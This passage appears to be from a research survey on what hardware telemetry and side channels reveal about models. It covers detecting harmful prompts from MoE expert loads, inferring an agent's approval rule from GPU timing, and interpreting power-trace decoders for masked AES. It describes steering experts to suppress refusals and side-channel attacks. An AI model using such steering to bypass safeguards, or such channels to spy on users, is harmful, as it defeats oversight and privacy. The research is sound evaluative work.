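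| Fact and version | Private state | Public state substituted | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition, first | 47 of 64 | 11 of 64 | 16 of 64 |
| Secret word, first | 48 of 64 | 25 of 64 | 16 of 64 |
| Condition, second | 49 of 64 | 18 of 64 | 16 of 64 |
| Secret word, second | 42 of 64 | 15 of 64 | 16 of 64 |

In the second version, the real scores are far above chance and the control scores are close to it, so the decoder must have been reading the private state. Fu and colleagues used a similar control when they estimated the ages of synthetic authors from a GPU's power draw. Their average error was 7.8 years with the real recordings and 11.3 years with the control recordings. Always guessing the median age from the training data also gave an average error of 11.3 years.

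These are choices among four options and a single number, which are much simpler than free text. None of the text and image experiments above includes a test with mismatched traces. The closest is the untrained network in the ScaAR study, which changes the model rather than the trace.

Another control uses random strings as the target text. Eight random lower-case letters contain 37.6 bits, and no knowledge of language can reduce that number, so the score from context alone is known exactly. Recovering the strings would be very convincing evidence that the text came from the emissions, but failure would be harder to interpret, because a decoder trained on ordinary text might reject the right letters in favour of a familiar word. None of these studies reports such a test on text. Nuriyev and Kulp chose their web text partly because it contains passwords and access keys, and scoring those strings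 separately would come close to such a test.

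## Judging a model's behaviour from the load on its experts

An auditor might want to detect harmful use of a model without reading users' conversations. In a mixture-of-experts model, each expert's workload could give a clue, because it varies with the text. *RouteScan* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector based on this idea. The detector counts the GPU threads (small units of parallel work) that run for each expert while the model reads a prompt.

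The counts come from a profiling tool on the machine, which also matches them to experts, so the counts are hardware telemetry rather than an external emission. RouteScan therefore tests what an observer could learn from expert loads if they could measure those loads almost perfectly.

The claim holds only if the thread counts show how many tokens each expert processed and the spread of tokens across the experts shows whether the prompt was harmful.

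### From thread counts to expert loads

Software can log every choice the router makes, so the true load on each expert can be known exactly. Lv and colleagues logged these choices for OLMoE, a small open model, on an RTX 5880 GPU. They compared the log with the thread counts for 4,923 operations, each of which ran one expert, and all the points lay on a straight line. A misleading count would have fallen off the line. *MoEcho* (2025), an attack paper, had already linked thread counts to expert loads on another GPU.

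The close fit isn't very surprising, since the number of threads the software launches depends on how much work there is. The researchers report this check for only one of their four models, but it would be easy to repeat on the others.

### From expert loads to "harmful"

No log records whether a prompt is harmful. Lv and colleagues took harmful prompts from public test collections and made a benign version of each by replacing the malicious words and keeping the phrasing. Their detector is a logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of each expert's share of the load and a few statistics about how evenly each layer spreads the load across its experts.

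The tests covered DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen1.5-MoE, gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE, with two types of GPU. Each time, the detector was trained on all but one of the prompt collections and tested on the remaining one. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random benign one, was between 0.919 and 0.999. Its accuracy was between 84.6% and 98.5%.

The paper gives no false-alarm rate, but one can be calculated from its accuracy and F1 scores if the two classes were the same size, as the pairing suggests. The last two columns below are calculated this way, for DeepSeek on an RTX A6000.

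| Collection left out of training | AUROC | Accuracy | Harmful prompts caught | Benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.998 | 95.5% | 91% | under 1% |
| StrongREJECT | 0.976 | 89.8% | 83% | 4% |
| CatHarmfulQA | 0.980 | 91.3% | 87% | 4% |
| HarmBench | 0.987 | 88.8% | 100% | 23% |

The detector ranks prompts well in all four collections, but the same alarm threshold flags almost no benign prompts in one and nearly a quarter of them in another. An auditor wouldn't know in advance which collection real traffic resembles. The tests didn't include ordinary requests, which might cause fewer false alarms than these deliberately similar ones.

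A new collection of prompts also doesn't necessarily cover a new kind of harm, because two collections can both include prompts about weapons or hacking. Leaving out every prompt on one subject would be a stricter test.

The label also describes the request rather than the model's response. RouteScan's recording ends before the model writes its answer, so a prompt counts as harmful whether the model refuses or complies.

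### What else could change the loads

*Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) cites earlier findings that tokens from particular subjects and languages tend to go to particular experts. If the harmful prompts in a test are mostly about explosives and the benign ones mostly about cooking, a detector that only distinguishes topics will appear to detect harm. The same error can occur if the two sets of prompts differ in length or template.

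The standard remedy is to use matched prompts, which differ only in whether they are harmful. RouteScan's pairs come fairly close, since they share a template and a language and are roughly the same length. But some of their words differ, and changing "bomb" to "bread" changes the topic as well as the harm.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, show that detectors of harmful prompts can respond to both phrasing and alarming words. They trained detectors on models' hidden states, rather than on routing, and these were over 98% accurate on prompts like those in their training data. When the researchers replaced the harmful content but kept the phrasing, the detectors recognised only 8% to 37% of the rewritten prompts as harmless. Rephrasing these harmless prompts raised the figure to 83% to 100%, so the detectors had evidently learned how harmful prompts are usually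 phrased. They also flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless prompts containing alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process.

Both halves of each RouteScan pair have the same phrasing, which protects the detector against the phrasing problem. But the pairs may make the problem of alarming words worse, because the replaced words are the only difference the detector can learn from. Lv and colleagues don't compare RouteScan with any other detector. A simple word counter would be a useful baseline, since Wang and colleagues found such classifiers 84% to 100% accurate on their own data. Auditors couldn't use a word counter without reading the prompts, but researchers could use one to find out how much RouteScan learns beyond vocabulary.

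Lv and colleagues also tested jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in text designed to get past a model's safeguards. With one type of wrapper in the training data, the detector's AUROC was at least 0.954 on two new types. But all the wrappers were compared with the same set of benign prompts, so the benign prompts can't have had matching wrappers. A detector that responded only to long or strange prompts might do just as well. Using each expert's share of the load removes much of the effect of length, but one of RouteScan's statistics is the fraction of experts that a prompt uses at all, and longer prompts will tend to use more. Testing benign requests inside the same wrappers would show whether the detector responds to the harmful request or only to the wrapper.

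The researchers found a template effect in their own privacy test. They tried to tell from the telemetry whether synthetic medical prompts described a severe illness, and got an AUROC of 0.765 when they split the prompts at random. When they tested on whole scenarios that they had left out of training, it fell to 0.448, slightly worse than guessing. (For cancer-related prompts it stayed at 0.746, so the telemetry does carry some information about the subject.)

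### How much of the routing depends on harm

In *RASET*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much routing differs between harmful and benign prompts on roughly the same topic. In one pair, the harmful prompt asks for a plan to hack into a government database and the benign one asks how to protect it. Their measure is zero when two prompts spread their tokens over the experts identically. It averaged 0.10 for the matched pairs, compared with 0.24 for random pairs of harmful prompts and 0.23 for random pairs of benign ones.

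The paper's appendix lists only seven matched pairs, and some differ in more than intent. One compares an attempt to seduce a married woman with advice on courting a girl. Part of the 0.10 is therefore probably due to topic, so the effect of harmful intent looks even smaller.

This doesn't contradict RouteScan's results. A classifier can use a small but consistent change, and an average distance doesn't show whether the change is consistent. But if topic has the larger effect, a detector can easily mistake an unfamiliar topic for a harmful one.

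Zhang and colleagues also ran three models on harmful prompts, pairing each prompt with one continuation that refused and one that complied. On average, the two continuations shared 7.2 to 7.9 of the eight most used experts in a layer, while refusals of different prompts shared only 5.3 to 6.7. An auditor who wants to know whether a model is refusing would therefore learn little from which experts are busiest.

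### Forcing and blocking experts

Researchers can use matched prompts to test whether harmfulness affects the routing, but they have to force the router to use certain experts, or block it from using them, to test whether the routing affects the model's behaviour.

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, studied six models and found experts that were active at different rates in paired examples of opposite behaviour, such as safe and unsafe answers. Switching these experts on or off changed how the models behaved, raising safety scores by up to 20% or lowering them by 41%.

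It is harder to show that these experts control the behaviour in normal use. Zhang and colleagues point out that forced routing can send tokens to experts unsuited to the topic, which produces vague or incoherent text. If a model stops refusing because its output no longer makes sense, we learn little about refusal. The experiment needs a check on answer quality and a control in which researchers force or block the same number of randomly chosen experts.

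Marbut and colleagues included a random control in a related experiment. They identified "safety experts" in three models, experts that the router chose at clearly different rates for harmful and harmless prompts. They used each expert's output to calculate an adjustment that might suppress refusals, rather than forcing or blocking the expert. In gpt-oss-20b without a system prompt, adjustments from safety experts led the model to answer 32% of harmful requests on average, compared with 12% for random experts. In Mixtral and OLMoE, safety experts had no significant advantage under any system prompt, and random experts did better under two of the system prompts used with Mixtral.

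RouteScan detects harmful prompts in OLMoE about as well as in the other models. It seems expert loads can be good evidence of a harmful prompt even when the experts that stand out have no special influence on refusal. The comparison is loose, because Marbut and colleagues counted only the top expert for each of a prompt's last five tokens. They suggest that some experts may recognise harmful requests while others produce the refusal. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, also found that in a model without experts, the best layer for changing a behaviour could come well before the best layer for detecting it.

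An intervention that fails to change a behaviour would also be inconclusive. Some models have shared experts that process every token, and the blocking method in *Routes of Reasoning* (2026) leaves these unchanged, so a behaviour could persist because it depends on them. Lv and colleagues report no intervention on the experts that RouteScan relies on. The obvious next experiment would be to force or block those experts and do the same to randomly chosen experts as a control.

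### Inferring an agent's approval rule

In *PolicySniff*, Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026) made a narrower claim with much more reliable labels. They studied an agent, which is a language model that can use tools, for example to delete files or send messages. Its instructions contained one of two rules, either to ask the user before any consequential action or to act without asking. They inferred which rule the agent had from delays that another program on the same GPU measured in its own work. This is a timing side channel inside a shared chip, so they did not measure an external emission either.

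The experimenters set the rule for every run, so they always knew the right answer. They also checked that the rule affected the agent's decisions, and in one blinded test, 94 of 96 consequential actions followed the active rule. The label "asks first" therefore has a definite meaning, whereas "harmful" depends on the judgment of whoever compiled the prompts.

Their matching was also stricter. Both rules had the same number of tokens and used the same action words in opposite roles. The model processed the rule before the timing began, and the observer then timed it reading a task that was identical under both rules, so the task's topic, language, length and template can't explain the result.

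In the largest test, of 120 scenarios, the decoder was right 94.2% of the time on its main measure, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers fixed the decoder in advance and recorded its predictions before looking at the true labels. On tasks where both rules led to the same decision, it still identified the rule 88.8% of the time, so it wasn't simply detecting what the agent was about to do.

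The evidence that routing causes the timing difference is good but less direct. In all 24 tasks of an earlier test, whichever rule made the model use more distinct experts also made it take longer. The researchers then replayed recorded routing patterns from another model as memory traffic on separate hardware. With the total traffic held equal, a decoder identified the rule 80.6% of the time from the original pattern and 47.8% of the time from traffic spread evenly over time. The pattern can therefore carry information about the rule, but the replay doesn't prove that the GPU's delays arose in the same way.

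The decoder may also have learned to recognise the wording of two texts rather than the rules they state. It compares each run with earlier runs of the same task under the same two texts, so it might not recognise another wording of "ask first", and it cannot report a third rule. New wordings would test this. The timing program also slowed the agent, increasing its median response time from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds in the largest test. The method also depends on software that runs each expert separately. Fu, Shao and colleagues examined software that batches experts together as well, and it launched the same sequence of operations at all 360 steps they recorded while the model was writing.

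### When an alarm is enough

One could reply that an alarm doesn't need to explain anything. If RouteScan flags a conversation and an authorised person reads it, that person can check whether the alarm was right. It hardly matters whether the detector responded to the user's intention or to the word "bomb", as long as enough of the flagged conversations are harmful to be worth the reader's time. That share also depends on how rare harmful conversations are.

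This works only if somebody can check the alarms. Lv and colleagues designed RouteScan for regulators who see the telemetry but not the prompts or answers, so a regulator would have to ask the company for the conversation or trust the detector. To trust it, the regulator needs some idea of what it responds to. Otherwise nobody can predict whether it will still work after the company updates the model or users start asking about something new. If it does respond to alarming words, it will also repeatedly flag the same people by mistake, such as security researchers and doctors, who use those words for good reasons.

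The reply fails completely when someone uses the alarm as evidence of what happened. An alarm can't show that the user meant harm, because a harmless question about the same subject might have loaded the same experts. It also can't show that the model helped, because RouteScan stops recording before the model answers.

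## Explaining neural networks trained to read power traces

Security engineers who test encryption chips need to know what their decoders respond to. A neural network trained on a chip's power traces may recover the key without showing the chip's designer what leaked. Several groups have therefore tried to explain these networks, which makes the decoder itself the target model. This setting is unusually good for testing explanations because experimenters who control the chip can record its hidden values and check each explanation against them.

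### Masked encryption and the ASCAD recordings

Many of these chips protect AES with masking, which splits a secret value into random shares that reveal it only when combined. With two shares, the chip handles a random number called the mask and a masked value. The masked value is the exclusive or (XOR) of the secret and the mask, which has a 1 wherever their binary digits differ.

The secret in these tests is usually the output of the S-box, a public lookup table that AES applies to each byte of the text after combining it with a byte of the key. Researchers who know the text and the key can calculate this output and train a decoder to predict it. The decoder has to find the signals of both shares and combine them without being given the masks.

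The standard benchmark is ASCAD, a public collection of electromagnetic traces from an 8-bit microcontroller running masked AES. One version uses a single key and another varies it. Because the masks are available, researchers can sort the traces by the value of a share and calculate a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) at each moment, which is the variance of the group averages divided by the variance within the groups. The SNR would be about 0.06 for the smart-card bit that Kocher and colleagues measured. Peaks in the SNR show when the chip leaks each share, and these points are the ground truth for many explanations.

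### Sudden jumps in performance

In *Interpreting Emergent Features in Deep Learning-based Side-channel Analysis*, a paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Karayalçin, Krček and Picek (2025) tried to explain how such decoders combine the shares. The paper's first version, *It's Not Just a Phase*, describes experiments on three public datasets, each with 10,000 test traces.

| Dataset | Signal and chip | Training traces | Decoder |
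|---|---|---|---|
| CHES_CTF | Power, 32-bit ARM | 30,000 | 4 layers of 40 neurons |
| ESHARD | Electromagnetic, 32-bit ARM | 90,000 | 4 layers of 40 neurons |
| ASCAD, variable key | Electromagnetic, 8-bit AVR | 200,000 | 6 layers of 100 neurons |

Decoders for masked chips often make no progress for a while and then improve suddenly. The researchers examined the networks just after these jumps, when what they had just learned should be easiest to find. On CHES_CTF, the decoder's predictions became more informative about new traces between the 15th and 40th passes through the training data, and again between the 70th and 85th.

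After the first jump, the decoder could distinguish S-box outputs with a high Hamming weight from those with a low one. After the second, it could also distinguish even weights from odd ones. The researchers plotted the activations (the neurons' outputs) along their principal components, the directions in which they vary most. After the first jump, traces with high weights lay along one diagonal of the plot and those with low weights along the other. After the second, even and odd weights alternated in a grid, with about nine changes along it. A byte has nine possible Hamming weights, so the researchers inferred that the two axes represented the weights of the two shares.

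Both patterns follow from the arithmetic of XOR. If the overlap is the number of positions where both shares have a 1, then

weight of secret = weight of mask + weight of masked value − 2 × overlap.

| Weight of mask | Weight of masked value | Possible weights of secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 2 |
| 7 | 7 | 0, 2 |
| 1 | 7 | 6, 8 |
| 1 | 2 | 1, 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 |

The secret's weight is low when the shares' weights are both low or both high, and high when one is low and the other high, which produces the two diagonals. The secret's weight equals the sum of the shares' weights minus twice their overlap, so it is even whenever that sum is even. An error of 1 in either share's weight makes an even result odd or an odd result even, which may be why the decoder learned this distinction later. The ESHARD decoder made only one jump and never learned to tell even weights from odd ones.

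Karayalçin and colleagues see the similar structures in the CHES_CTF and ESHARD decoders as evidence that separately trained networks learn similar solutions. This evidence is limited because the two decoders had the same design and both chips leaked mainly Hamming weights.

### Recovering the masks

A pattern in a plot only suggests a hypothesis about how the decoder works. Interpretability researchers would normally test it by changing one feature of the input. Here, they would swap a trace for one with a different mask but the same masked value and see whether the output changed as predicted. Karayalçin and colleagues couldn't do this because they treated the masks as unknown, as an outside evaluator would have to.

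They used activation patching to intervene inside the decoder instead. They set one principal component to a fixed value near a corner of the grid, as if one share always had a weight of 0, and let the rest of the network run. If the hypothesis is right, the predicted weight should match the other share's weight. If they fix the first share's weight at 8, the prediction should be 8 minus the other share's weight.

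The decoder seldom predicts extreme weights, so they ranked the traces by how strongly the patched decoder favoured high weights over low ones. They then assigned weights to match the known frequencies for random masks, giving the lowest 1/256 of the traces a weight of 0, the next 8/256 a weight of 1, and so on. With 10,000 traces, these groups contain about 39 and 312 traces. This guarantees that the recovered weights have the correct distribution, so the method can be judged only by how well it ranks the traces.

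To check the recovered shares, the researchers used them to calculate the SNR at each moment. On CHES_CTF, one share produced peaks while the chip was loading and preparing the mask, and the other produced peaks later, while it was handling the masked S-box output. The order is right, but the peaks alone are weaker evidence than they look, because the recovered values are calculated from the traces and would correlate with the samples the decoder uses even if they weren't the masks.

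Comparing the recovered Hamming weights with those of the true masks avoids this circularity. On ESHARD, plots of the two look much alike, but *It's Not Just a Phase* doesn't report what percentage of traces received the correct weight. That figure would make the result much easier to judge, since a random ranking would be right for about 20% of traces.

The researchers also made several choices by hand. On CHES_CTF they fixed the component at −20 because this separated the groups more clearly, and on ASCAD they moved to an earlier layer when the first patch didn't work. With enough layers, components and values to choose from, one might find a convincing pattern by chance. A useful control would be to fix randomly chosen directions in the same way and compare the results with the true masks.

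### A partial failure on ASCAD

The ASCAD chip does not leak the weight of the whole byte so simply. Its decoder first learned the two lowest bits of the S-box input, between the 8th and 12th passes, and then the two lowest bits of the output. Two bits have four possible values, but the plots showed a three-by-three grid because the signals for two of those values largely overlapped and the decoder could hardly tell them apart.

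These four bits sort the S-box outputs into 16 groups. To find out how much of the decoder's behaviour the bits explain, Karayalçin and colleagues trained a linear classifier on its last layer to predict only the group, then spread each group's probability evenly over its outputs. These predictions carried 2.47 bits of information about the S-box output, compared with 2.58 for the full decoder. This is good evidence about which information the decoder uses, but it doesn't show how the decoder combines the shares to obtain it.

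Patching only partly recovered the ASCAD shares. They fell into two or three groups instead of four, and combining the recovered shares of the S-box input didn't give the correct bits. Anyone who knows the text and the key can check these bits without having the masks. Passing the check wouldn't prove the shares correct, however, because reversing every bit in both shares would leave their XOR, and so the secret, unchanged.

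### Where the chip leaks

Attribution methods score each sample in a trace by its influence on the decoder's prediction, but they do not explain how the decoder uses the sample. Gradient methods measure how quickly the prediction changes as a sample changes. Occlusion methods remove a sample, or a window of samples, and measure the effect on the prediction. Researchers can then compare the highest scores with the SNR peaks of the recorded shares.

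*LEAX* (Lei and Wressnegger, 2025) found that earlier methods didn't satisfactorily locate the leakage in masked chips. A single trace contains so little information that explanations of different traces varied drastically. An attack therefore adds up weak evidence from many traces, and an explanation can do the same. But Lei and Wressnegger argue that averaging only the explanations for the correct key's values isn't enough, because features that support other values can hide the useful ones.

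Lei and Wressnegger's method, LEAX, calculates an average map for each of the 256 possible S-box outputs and subtracts the influence of the others. The maps fall into two groups. The leakage points have the highest scores in one group and the lowest in the other, so an analyst who looked only at the maps could choose the wrong one. LEAX chooses between them by removing samples, starting with those each map scores lowest, and keeping the map that leaves the attack more effective. Lei and Wressnegger report that it clearly outperformed earlier explanations on ASCAD and two other datasets.

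Redundancy makes scores misleading here too, as it did in the website-recognition experiments. If a chip leaks the same secret at several points in the trace, removing one sample barely changes the prediction, so that sample gets a low score even though it contains leaked information.

Gammell, Raghunathan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Localize Leakage of Cryptographic Sensitive Variables*, tested methods for locating leakage on synthetic data. Each example had a secret bit, one irrelevant reading, and pairs of noisy readings. One reading in each pair showed a random mask and the other showed the masked bit. Because the researchers had created the data, they knew that every reading except the irrelevant one leaked. For each method, they counted the leaking readings that scored no higher than the irrelevant one. Earlier neural-network methods failed as the number of pairs grew, while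 a new method, Adversarial Leakage Localization (ALL), still worked with up to 64 times as many pairs as the best earlier method could handle.

ALL trains a decoder against a source of noise that tries to make it fail. The noise removes sample t with probability γₜ, but has a fixed budget C:

Σ γₜ / (1 − γₜ) = C.

The penalty for removing a sample is 1 unit if it is removed half the time, 9 if 90% of the time, and 99 if 99% of the time. This penalty prevents the noise from removing everything, so training concentrates the noise on the samples whose removal harms the decoder's performance most. If the decoder starts to rely on another pair of samples, the noise shifts to that pair too. After training, γₜ is the leakage score.

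The researchers also simulated AES traces in which they knew when the leaking instructions ran. ALL gave peaks at the right times. When they delayed an instruction by a random amount, its peak spread over the times when the instruction could run. For real traces, they measured how well each method's ranking of the samples agreed with the average SNR of the known leaking variables. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

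| Method | ASCAD, fixed key | ASCAD, variable key | DPAv4 | AES-HD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Removing one sample | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Removing pairs of windows | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| ALL | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.22 |

ALL has a clear advantage on ASCAD, where a decoder has to combine two shares, but little or none on DPAv4 and AES-HD, where single samples reveal the secret. Even a perfect method might score below 1, because samples that leak nothing have no true order.

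### What leaks and what the decoder uses

A low score in this table doesn't prove that an attribution is unfaithful to the decoder. The SNR shows where the chip leaks, whereas an attribution should show which samples a particular decoder uses. If the decoder relies on one pair of shares and ignores two others, a faithful attribution should mark only that pair, and it would score lower here for missing the rest. ALL keeps retraining its decoder while the noise changes, so its result describes the chip more than any finished decoder.

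Another test by Gammell and colleagues comes closer to measuring faithfulness. They kept only the samples that a method scored highest and measured how well a trained attack network still ranked the correct key among 256 candidates. Lower ranks are better, and guessing would give an average of about 128. On the variable-key version of ASCAD, the average rank was 104 with ALL's samples and 96 with the samples chosen by removing pairs of windows. So removing pairs of windows agreed less with the known leaks but found samples that were more useful to the network. On the fixed-key version, ALL was slightly ahead, at 107 against 108.

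The researchers treat this as a test for samples that wrongly received high scores, so ALL may simply have given high scores to more of the wrong samples on the variable-key traces. One could separate the two explanations by erasing all but one known pair of leaks from the traces and then training a decoder on the edited traces. A faithful attribution for that decoder should mark only the remaining pair.

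### Leaks missing from the ground truth

Even when the internal values are recorded, a list of leaks may be incomplete. Gammell and colleagues recount that the creators of ASCAD explained the leakage in its fixed-key version with two pairs of internal variables. In 2022, Egger and colleagues found additional variables that contributed to the leakage. The masks had been available all along, but researchers still had to work out which combinations of them the chip handled.

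Before 2022, a method that marked one of these extra leaks would have appeared wrong, which could make the better of two methods look worse. In an invented example, methods A and B each mark 100 samples. Of A's samples, 60 are on the original list, 30 are real leaks missing from it, and 10 leak nothing. Of B's, 80 are on the original list and 20 leak nothing. A is right 60% of the time against the original list and 90% against the complete one, while B is right 80% of the time against both.

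For the variable-key version, Gammell and colleagues followed the later analysis and used eight internal variables, including three pairs from which one can calculate the S-box output. ALL identified the leakage of all three pairs, while the strongest earlier method clearly identified only one. The comparison might have favoured ALL less if they had used fewer variables.

Researchers can test marked samples without any list. Gammell and colleagues gave the highest-scoring samples to a separate statistical attack and counted the traces it needed to find the key. On the variable-key version, the attack needed an average of 394 traces with ALL's samples and 710 with the next best method's, although the second figure varied widely between runs. On the fixed-key version, it needed 459 and 642. If an attack using the marked samples succeeds on new traces, at least some of those samples leak, even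 if no one has explained why.

This test can't show that a method found every leak, since a few good samples may be enough for the attack to succeed. OccPOI looks for a small set of samples that is sufficient for the decoder. On one public-key dataset, its agreement with the known leaks was only 0.07, but the attack using its samples needed 1.08 traces on average, compared with 1.11 for ALL. OccPOI's map may be a good account of what one decoder needs, but it is a poor guide for a designer who wants to remove every leak.

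If a marked sample isn't on the list, an analyst can look up which instruction the chip was executing then and calculate the values it was handling. If one of those values has a high SNR at that sample, the list was incomplete. The analyst should confirm the match on fresh traces, because one of many candidate variables may match by chance. If nothing matches, the attribution may still be right, since the analyst may not have thought of the right variable.

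### A decoder made of logical rules

One can also avoid the problem of explaining a finished decoder by training one whose workings are readable from the start. Yap, Benamira and colleagues (2023), in *Peek into the Black-Box*, used a truth-table network. A truth table lists a unit's output for every combination of its binary inputs, and after training, the whole network can be rewritten as logical formulas. For one bit, the formula for removing a mask would be

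secret = (mask AND NOT masked value) OR (NOT mask AND masked value).

This is XOR written with simpler operations. Yap and colleagues report that the network could learn the exact masking scheme in a best-case setting. They also used the network's formulas to locate the leakage points, first in simulated traces and then in real ones from ASCAD and a hardware version of AES.

Researchers use activation patching to test whether a proposed mechanism matches the decoder. The formulas don't need this test, because they and the trained network are the same function. Someone can still misinterpret the formulas, however. Calling one input "the mask" is a claim about the chip, and checking it requires the recorded masks. Formulas that depend on many samples may also be too long for a person to understand.

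Yap and colleagues report that moving to real traces was not straightforward, and that they had to adapt the network to traces with thousands of samples. Lei and Wressnegger say that readable designs are still limited to short inputs, and mention one that takes twelve samples. The formulas also explain only the truth-table network, and a different decoder trained on the same traces may use other leaks.

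### Large models without recorded masks

Karayalçin and colleagues worked without the masks, but they knew that the masks were random and that two shares combined by XOR to give a value they could calculate. This let them make precise predictions, such as that fixing one share's weight at 0 would make the output follow the other's. Their decoders had 160 or 600 neurons, while a large language model has vastly more. For most of a large language model's behaviour, nobody knows which intermediate variables exist or how they combine, so there is no equivalent of the XOR formula for testing a proposed variable such as "intends to refuse".

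Developers can apply some of these checks to large models. They can patch a model's internal components in the same way, and they can test whether the variables in the explanation combine to give the model's known output, a test that the recovered shares on ASCAD failed. Neither check requires a record of the hidden variables, but several different explanations might pass both.

Researchers can also plant a hidden variable. For example, they could give a language model a task that depends on a random number, record the number, and test whether the method recovers it without access to the prompt. A failure would count against the method, but a success would be harder to generalize to variables the model developed on its own during training. Networks built to run a known algorithm provide a stricter test.

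Decoders for GPU traces are closer to the AES case. Researchers can compare an attribution with a profiler's log of which operations ran when, though a marked moment with no matching entry might be a mistake or an activity the profiler doesn't record. Even an attribution that marks the right moments doesn't identify the physical cause of the signal, and researchers got that cause wrong in the website-recognition attack. The attribution also explains only the decoder. An engineer can trace a marked sample back to a particular AES step, but with a language model the same procedure would lead only to a matrix multiplication.

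## Testing explanations on networks built to run a known algorithm

Researchers can choose an algorithm and build a network that runs it. They then know the correct explanation in advance, whereas no log records the algorithm of an ordinary language model. Interpretability researchers test their methods this way, with full access to the network's internal values. Researchers could test explanations drawn from hardware emissions the same way, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

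### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose instructions roughly match the parts of a transformer. An instruction that changes each item of a sequence separately becomes a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that works on one position at a time. An instruction that moves information between positions becomes an attention head.

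One of their programs calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the text "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The program marks each "x" with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, then averages the marks so far. Tracr represents these steps as a graph and lists the values each step can produce. It translates each step into an MLP or an attention head and places these in layers so that every step runs after the ones it depends on. It then combines the parts into a complete model and outputs the weights. In the finished network, an MLP produces the marks and an attention head in the next layer averages them.

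Tracr reserves a separate part of the network's working memory for each variable, so a researcher can look up where each one is stored. But Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most weights in a Tracr network are zero and that its features don't share neurons, whereas features in trained networks often do. A method that works on a Tracr network may therefore fail on a trained one. This problem is even more serious for emissions, because the power a chip draws depends on the numbers it handles, so a decoder might recognise a Tracr network just from its zeros.

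### Swapping a value between two runs

Suppose a network receives three bits, a, b and c, and outputs the majority value. Hypothesis A is that it stores a + b, then adds c and outputs 1 if the total is at least 2. Hypothesis B is that it stores b + c and then adds a. Both procedures give the same output for all eight possible inputs, so no test of the outputs can distinguish the hypotheses.

An interchange intervention can. The experimenter runs the network on one input, copies an internal value from that run into a run on another input, and compares the new output with the explanation's prediction. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical treatment of the method, traces it to work from 2020 and 2021. In the majority network, the experimenter could copy the stored value from the run on (1,1,0) into the run on (0,0,0):

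| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| Stored value | a + b | b + c |
| Its value for (1,1,0) | 2 | 1 |
| Bit still to be added, from (0,0,0) | c = 0 | a = 0 |
| Total after the swap | 2 | 1 |
| Predicted output | 1 | 0 |

If the network outputs 1, hypothesis B is wrong about the value at that location.

The hypotheses disagree on only 24 of the 64 possible swaps. If the network stores a + b, hypothesis B will still predict the output correctly for the other 40, or 62.5%. Because a wrong explanation can be right on most swaps, an explanation's score means little without the scores of rival explanations or a set of swaps chosen to separate them.

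### Training more realistic networks

InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit, meaning a set of components and connections that performs a task. Their training method uses swaps and extends a method from *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021). Researchers first decide which component should hold which variable of a program. They then make the same swap in the program and in the network, and training adjusts the weights when the two outputs differ.

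The earlier method never swapped components that had no assigned role, so these could end up doing part of the calculation. Gupta and colleagues added a penalty that applies when swapping one of these components changes the output. They trained their 16 main models until every swap of an assigned or unassigned component in the validation data gave the right result.

The weight distributions of these networks are much closer than Tracr's to those of ordinarily trained networks. But some components outside the circuit affected the output when the researchers set them to zero instead of swapping their values. The researchers acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many others consider zeroing unreliable.

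Each network is tiny and performs one task. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find the right circuit in these networks won't give faithful results on a large model. That is probably a good rule, but methods that rely on gradients (how much the output responds to small changes) may be an exception. The team found that gradients in their networks were unusually small, possibly because of the strict training. This could make these methods perform worse than they would on ordinary networks.

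### What the benchmarks measure

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compare interpretability methods on four tasks. One part of their benchmark tests whether a method can find a circuit that behaves like the whole network. It scores a circuit C from a network N as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the margin by which the network prefers the right answer to the answer for an altered input, and ∅ is the network with every component disabled. If the margin is 10 for the whole network, 2 with everything disabled and 8 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 6/8, or 0.75.

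This score measures behaviour, and the true circuit is known for only one of the networks, which Mueller and colleagues trained in the InterpBench style. There they could calculate the chance that a method ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it. The best method scored 0.81 and a random ranking 0.44. Testing each connection by patching scored only 0.28, although the same method had found the circuits that best reproduced GPT-2's behaviour on a similar task. It may have done badly because the researchers ran it on fewer examples. Still, the result is a reason not to use reproduced behaviour as a substitute for the true circuit.

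The other part of MIB uses interchange interventions to test whether a network stores a particular variable. For example, 17 + 25 requires carrying a 1, while 30 + 47 does not. If a network carries digits, copying its carry value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. In Llama 3.1 8B, the most successful search matched such predictions 65% of the time in its best layer. Mueller and colleagues call this only a faint sign of success, and the results for Gemma 2 2B were at chance. The models may not carry digits, or the methods may have failed to find the carry. Testing the methods on a network trained to carry digits would help separate these possibilities.

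*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that newer methods, which use non-linear functions to locate variables, have substantially improved scores. However, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if these functions can be arbitrarily complex, then under reasonable assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. A higher score from a more flexible function may therefore be weaker evidence.

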